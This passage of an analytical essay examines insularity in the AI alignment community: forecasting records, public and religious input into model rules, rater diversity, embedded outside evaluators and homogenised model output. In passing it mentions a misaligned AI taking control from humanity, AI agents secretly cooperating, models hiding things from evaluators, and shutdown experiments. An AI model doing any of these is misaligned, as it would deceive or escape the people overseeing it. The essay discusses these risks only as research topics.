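Respondents were less accurate about what their colleagues believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought most others did. They tended to disagree that improving AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but expected the community to agree. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about two and a half, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and the ability to collaborate. But they accurately predicted which research directions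 others would find promising.

Misjudging colleagues' views can do damage even if everyone's own views are sensible. A researcher who wrongly believes that everyone else expects AGI within five years might abandon a ten-year project or never seek funding for one. Cremer described effective altruists who kept quiet for fear of looking unintelligent, and overestimating how much colleagues value intelligence would make that fear worse.

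The same results are also mild evidence against conformity. If people had adopted the view they guessed the community held, their own answers would have matched their guesses. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that a few prominent writers expect AGI soon and write about it often, so readers mistake their opinion for the average one.

*What just happened?* makes the more serious accusation that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade, and helped the three leading AGI companies to do so "under the banner of safety". Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something had gone wrong.

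If this accusation is right, the harm is much greater than duplicated papers. Close ties probably contributed, since people are slower to criticise companies that employ their friends and may later hire them. But other companies with less interest in safety might have built similar systems a little later anyway. We can't settle the question by looking at the community alone.

### The community's record of predictions

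This small community also took rapid AI progress seriously long before most experts did. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment, and worries about existential risk from AI, as "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Meanwhile, members of the community were building careers on the expectation that AI would become extremely powerful, and they were right about that when the academics were wrong.

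Their specific forecasts often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2014 Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that, at the current rate of improvement, a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In a discussion published in early 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Cotra estimated in 2020 that AI would transform the world by around 2050, and two years later moved the date to about 2040.

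AI researchers in general had to revise their forecasts more. In surveys run by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047.

The community did worse at predicting how powerful AI would work. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the community had relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi said that people had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the most advanced systems got their abilities from huge amounts of data. Alex Turner criticised Bostrom for treating systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, as inherently inclined to seek control of the reward signal. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable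 general-purpose models to experiment on.

The alignment community's most important prediction, that a misaligned system could take control from humanity, can't be scored yet. A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress makes the community's members only slightly more credible about this risk, because someone can foresee a powerful technology and still be wrong about what it will do.

Being close-knit probably helped the alignment community start work on superintelligence early. A student who worried about superintelligence in 2012 would have found little encouragement in most computer science departments, but could find colleagues and money in this community. Zollman's models may help explain this, since in them an unpopular idea survives longer among people who don't hear every discouraging signal from the majority. The community made AI research as a whole more varied, even though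 it was uniform itself.

Yet people could reach the same conclusion without belonging to the group. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. We also pay attention to this group partly because its bet paid off, which creates a selection problem. Many other tight-knit groups have made dramatic predictions that failed, and nobody includes them when asking whether closeness helps people predict the future.

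It is easier to blame insularity for the errors about how AI would work. We would expect such errors from people who had learned from the same few authors, although the lack of models to test also explains a lot. On balance, insularity seems to have helped the community preserve an important idea but hindered it in working out the details. The benefit is smaller now that governments and universities take the idea seriously, and mistakes in the details matter more.

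### Changing the rules without changing the members

A field might reduce these errors without changing who works in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight rules for how safety researchers should support their claims. Researchers would have to register their hypotheses in advance, report failures as well as successes, and publish criticism alongside their papers. For any major safety claim, they would also have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. They could withhold dangerous details if they listed what they left out and explained why.

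In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. The sample is tiny, and Navaie was the only rater. Navaie also notes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research, so insularity can't be the whole explanation.

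Rules like these would probably have caught many of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found. For instance, a hostile team could have rerun a shutdown experiment with desserts. But the rules would be less likely to catch an assumption that the hostile team shares, and they apply only to claims that somebody has made. If only one lab adopted them, it would publish more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem for the whole field to solve together.

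Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest that safety and ethics researchers should focus on problems they share. They distinguish this from bringing the two communities together socially and from reconciling their worldviews. Someone who fears extinction and someone who considers that fear a distraction can still work together on a benchmark they both need.

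To find shared problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They collected many of the safety papers from the websites of labs and individual researchers, so their sample covers work that Roytburg and Miller left out. Researchers in both fields were concerned about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two sets of papers have also grown more similar in language over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of this by making all papers sound alike. If the convergence is real, ideas are spreading between the fields even where researchers don't write papers together.

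They also warn against dividing the work too neatly, with one field handling fairness and the other alignment, because both may then neglect the problems they share. One such problem is safety filters that mistake African American English for abuse. The people who build the filters and the people who study dialect could work on that together without agreeing about extinction risk. Starting with a problem that matters to only one field would be harder, because that field would first have to persuade the other that the problem was worth its time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, for example, that safety papers rarely discuss people having no way to challenge an automated decision, and that ethics papers rarely discuss AI agents that secretly cooperate with each other.

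## Whether outside input can replace a more varied staff

An AI lab can hear from people without hiring them. A team building a chatbot that advises welfare claimants could survey claimants, pay them to rate its answers, let an outside group inspect the model, or ask another model what a claimant might object to. Each is easier than changing who works at the lab, and the leading labs already do versions of all four. Whether these methods can replace a more varied staff depends on how good the outside views are and what the lab does with the ones it dislikes.

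### Asking the public about a model's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, made an early attempt to use outside input in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. The researchers kept the statements that people with different outlooks supported, edited them into a list of principles, and trained a model on the list. Roughly half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own rules, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

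Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models, so the public supplied something the staff had left out. But the method dropped statements that divided the participants, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. People with different worldviews disagree most about such questions, and the experiment left those questions for the company to decide.

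OpenAI has run similar exercises on its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller study of similar size. The study's participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

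To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model use the Spec to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so 80% is fairly high. But the model had also learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI points out, so it may have agreed with the participants partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

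OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, on principle or because they were impractical. It was less willing to change the rules that users and developers can't override than the defaults they can. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI has some good reasons for caution. For example, a person who ranks four answers about an election isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign requests a million tailored messages. But the company chose the prompts, wrote or generated the answers, interpreted the results and decided which proposals to accept. The participants could only influence questions that OpenAI had already thought of, and all of them could read English.

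### Who writes the current rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and that staff from many departments approve the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of the Spec. OpenAI says it was pleasantly surprised that staff can often reach real consensus once they state the trade-offs precisely. Precise wording may well clear up misunderstandings, but colleagues who started with similar values would also find it easy to agree.

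Anthropic's constitution for Claude has fewer authors. Anthropic introduced the current version in January 2026 and states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). According to Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, the document is 84 pages long and is meant to give Claude "good judgment" instead of a list of rules. Its acknowledgements list Amanda Askell, a philosopher, as the writer of most of the text. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and good values. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drafted much of the material on what Claude is. Several Claude models commented on drafts and sometimes wrote the first version of a passage.

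The acknowledgements also list 17 outside commenters. At least six are known for their work in effective altruism or AI safety, including Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. Others are lawyers, such as Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. The only two with clerical titles, Bishop Paul Tighe and Father Brendan McGuire, are both Catholic. All of them may have given excellent advice, but a Muslim jurist or a Confucian scholar would probably have raised more objections that the authors hadn't considered than a sixth commenter from the safety community.

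### What the religious scholars changed

Anthropic has since consulted much more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, reports discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to know how good character forms and how it survives pressure.

In one of these discussions, scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can serve as an external conscience. This led Anthropic's researchers to test a tool that Claude could use mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and in versions that built the tool into its decision-making, Claude misbehaved much less often on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder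 and how much from pausing. Either way, outsiders with an unusual background prompted a technical idea without joining the staff, which is good evidence that labs can get new perspectives through consultation.

Anthropic also influenced the outsiders it consulted. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) carries a report by Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times, who interviewed 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. Olah wanted to learn from their traditions and to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious. Many of the guests arrived sceptical about AI consciousness and left ready to take it seriously, and at least a few became converts. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a company that invites people to private meetings, chooses the subject and supplies most of the evidence may end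 up with advisers who think more like its staff.

Many participants also had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare the advice the company received with what it did. But the agreements haven't stopped public criticism. Rabbi Mois Navon, who attended one of the meetings, published a close reading of the constitution that draws on Jewish thought and recommends revisions. Navon argues it would be wiser to treat Claude as psychologically sensitive but not sentient. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to define the document's ethical terms by reference to human rights law.

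Anthropic invited outside criticism when it published the constitution, but it has no duty to respond. And because the constitution relies more on judgement than on rules, even a careful reader may struggle to tell whether a particular piece of advice had any effect.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

Labs also shape models by paying people to rate answers and training the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. A lab with a uniform staff could recruit varied raters. Demographic groups differ somewhat in what they find harmful, so the choice of raters could change the model.

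In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each five exchanges with a chatbot on subjects related to gender. The chatbot had no safety training, so some of its answers were offensive. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who judged the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time.

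The researchers then trained separate copies of a model on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven models, then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the trained models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness.

The choice of raters made a small but consistent difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on Black participants'.

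Those last two results need careful interpretation because conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so their ratings probably changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini then judged which models had improved. The researchers found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but those experts have their own standard. The results don't establish that white liberals know best what emotional awareness is. But a lab that selects raters to get the highest score may drop the groups whose views it was trying to include.

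How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model that had no such training.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Took one person's rating | 14.6 |
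| Used only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between using women's ratings and men's. A majority vote discards minority judgments, for example that two people out of five found an answer toxic. The result for unanimous answers may have been poor simply because people agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, which left the model little to learn from.

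Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that a lab shouldn't discard disagreement among the raters it already has. They also found a tradeoff in pursuing several values together. Training a model for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by about 16 points, compared with 24 when low toxicity was the only aim.

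The study used fairly small models, two rich countries and one subject, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a frontier model. But engineers at any lab that uses raters face the same decisions about which prompts to show the raters, how to combine their answers and which aim comes first. A lab could recruit raters from every country and still lose most of what they contributed by taking a majority vote.

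### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs use surveys and ratings to learn what outsiders think of their products. Since October 2026, a few outsiders have also been able to see how the labs work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the testing group METR has access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it can require redactions in certain categories. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

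METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

This arrangement also has limits. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

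That trust is harder to give if the evaluators are too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in a blog post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR accepts no payment from the labs but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges also suspects that a $10 million grant to METR came indirectly from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone planned this.

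Gyges treats all this as a conflict of interest, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is some evidence that the conflict isn't crippling. For diversity, the bigger problem is that an evaluator can be honest, own no shares and have no friends at the company, yet still share its assumptions. Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and independence there means having no financial or operational stake. An evaluator who learned about AI risk from the same books and forums as Anthropic's staff could meet both criteria.

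METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all specialise in testing or interpreting models, so they are well placed to notice when a model is hiding something. Few other organisations could do this work. They are less likely to ask whether an assistant's advice about ageing parents assumes that the user's independence comes first. Accenture and SecureBio bring different expertise, and Anthropic is talking to Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and employs some critics of the large labs. A tenants' union or a council of churches would widen the range of perspectives further, though it would need technical help to use the access.

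Even an ideal evaluator can only report. The company still decides whether to release the model.

### Models that stand in for people

A lab might ask an AI model to represent the views of welfare claimants or Confucians instead of finding people from those groups. Models are trained on far more text than any employee has read, including court records, sermons and complaints about welfare offices. If the team behind the welfare-fraud system had asked a current model for innocent reasons why someone might change address often, the answer would very likely have included eviction, even if nobody on the team had ever been evicted.

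This is a serious point in favour of outside input because it weakens the claim that a group can't find its own blind spots. But the model is better at listing considerations than at weighing them as a real person would. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. If a lab uses one of these models to simulate a thousand citizens, they may all have nearly the same preferences.

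OpenAI saw a smaller failure in its work on the Model Spec. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the participants' disagreements and proposed changes, while a researcher did the same by hand. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The model missed this, even though it had the same rankings and explanations.

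A simulated opponent also doesn't believe the view it defends, and Mill thought it essential to hear arguments from people who believe them. It has no reason to keep objecting after the team has moved on, and it can't resign or talk to a journalist.

### How narrow the models' answers are

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured how many of the valid answers to a question a model gives. Coverage is the overlap between the set of valid answers, A, and the set of answers the model produces, A′. Coverage is narrow if this overlap falls below a threshold chosen for the task.

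Mathematicians know around 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When the researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times, the models gave Euclid's every time. When they asked 100 times for a piece about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. A hundred people asked separately would also often name Einstein, so the 6% exaggerates how unusual the models are. Asking directly for alternatives produced more of them, but a substantial gap remained.

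Kirsten and colleagues distinguish this kind of breadth from fair representation of groups. A model could quote one African, one Asian and one European physicist and still omit nearly everything that physicists in each place know. Varied raters might therefore make a model fairer without widening the range of ideas it presents.

Training models to behave well may be part of the cause. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews research in which models produced a narrower range of concepts and language after alignment training than before it. Increasing the randomness of a model's output mostly made it less coherent, not more original. Some narrowing is intended, such as refusing to explain how to poison a reservoir, but the training seems to narrow harmless answers too.

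Rios-Sialer also asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When Rios-Sialer began the story with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. Newer models may do better with nurses, but the example shows that asking a model for something unusual doesn't guarantee getting it.

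### Research by copies of one model

Narrow output matters more when models do the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is clear, although the figure is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models.

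The variety of the human staff could matter less if Claude designs some of the experiments. If it designs a quarter of them, the engineers' schooling and politics have less influence on that quarter. Claude can also draw on more methods than any of the engineers, and a lab can tell one copy to reason like a physicist and another like an economist.

There are stronger reasons to think human variety will matter more. Copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. If their errors correlated at 0.5, a thousand copies would be worth about two independent judges by the formula for correlated error. A field of 1,100 people with mixed backgrounds could have been worth far more. Switching some of the work to a rival's model would help, but Kirsten and colleagues found that several leading models all defaulted to Euclid, so errors may also be correlated across models.

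Each person who remains also directs more work. A researcher who once ran one experiment at a time may now choose the questions for fifty agents, and if she overlooks a possibility, all fifty will probably overlook it unless she asks them to look further. Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution that a handful of people wrote. If they gave too little weight to some moral concern, Claude may do the same when it judges which research is worth pursuing. Nobody has measured this, but a small group's outlook could spread through a whole research programme this way.

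AI will probably reduce the need for staff who supply facts and methods that are already written down. It also means more depends on the few people who choose the aims and decide which of the models' answers to believe.

### Who chooses the questions

The main objection to all these substitutes is that the lab decides what to ask and what to ignore, whereas someone on the staff can raise a problem that nobody asked about. OpenAI picked the prompts and rejected some of the public's proposals, and Anthropic picked the scholars. Ali and colleagues' raters judged answers to questions that researchers had selected with gender-related keywords, so a rater who thought the chatbot's main fault was its attitude to old people had nowhere to record that opinion.

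Defenders of outside input reply that a few hires can't represent billions of people. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate what share of the public holds an opinion to within about three percentage points. Six new employees are too few for such an estimate, and as Táíwò's work on elite capture suggests, anyone who gets a job at a frontier lab is likely to be unusual for the group they come from. Outsiders can also criticise the company without risking their jobs.

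The reply is correct about representation, and labs that want to know what people think should ask them instead of guessing from their own staff. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a former caseworker on the team could notice that a question is missing without representing a billion people.

Hiring a caseworker might also achieve little. Among medical inventors, having more women changed what teams invented only where women led them, and a junior caseworker whose manager ignores her has no more influence than a survey participant. Both the outsider and the new employee need some say over the agenda, and a lab can give that to people it doesn't employ. It could let outside groups write a fifth of the prompts in each public survey, publish every proposal it rejects with its reasons, and let evaluators choose some of their own subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps in this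 direction by publishing their rules and inviting criticism, but both still decide what to do with that criticism.

### A fair comparison

A company could find out which approach works best by giving the same job to many small teams. Suppose each team had two weeks to write the rules and safety tests for a chatbot that advises welfare claimants. All the teams would use the same AI model and have the same total budget, and the experimenters would randomly assign them to one of four conditions:

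- Four engineers with similar backgrounds work alone.
- Four such engineers can also survey claimants, using questions they write themselves.
- Four such engineers work with a claimants' group that writes its own questions, and they must answer each of its objections in writing.
- Two engineers work with a former claimant and a caseworker, who have equal authority over the result.

The experimenters would score each team's tests against a list of failures that users had reported in similar products. None of the teams would have seen the list. Claimants who had taken no part would then read the rules and judge whether they were fair, without knowing who had written them.

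If the engineers with a survey did as well as the mixed teams, labs could reasonably rely on outside input instead of a more varied staff, at least for this kind of work. If they did well only when the claimants' group chose the questions, control of the agenda would matter most, and the makeup of the staff wouldn't matter much. If the mixed teams still did better than everyone else, having such people present from day to day would provide something that consultation can't.

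With 50 teams in each condition, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the average team in one condition beat about 71% of the teams in another. Detecting smaller differences would take more teams. The company could also add a fifth condition, in which four similar engineers consult a hundred copies of the model playing claimants. This would be by far the cheapest option, so it would be useful to know what it misses.
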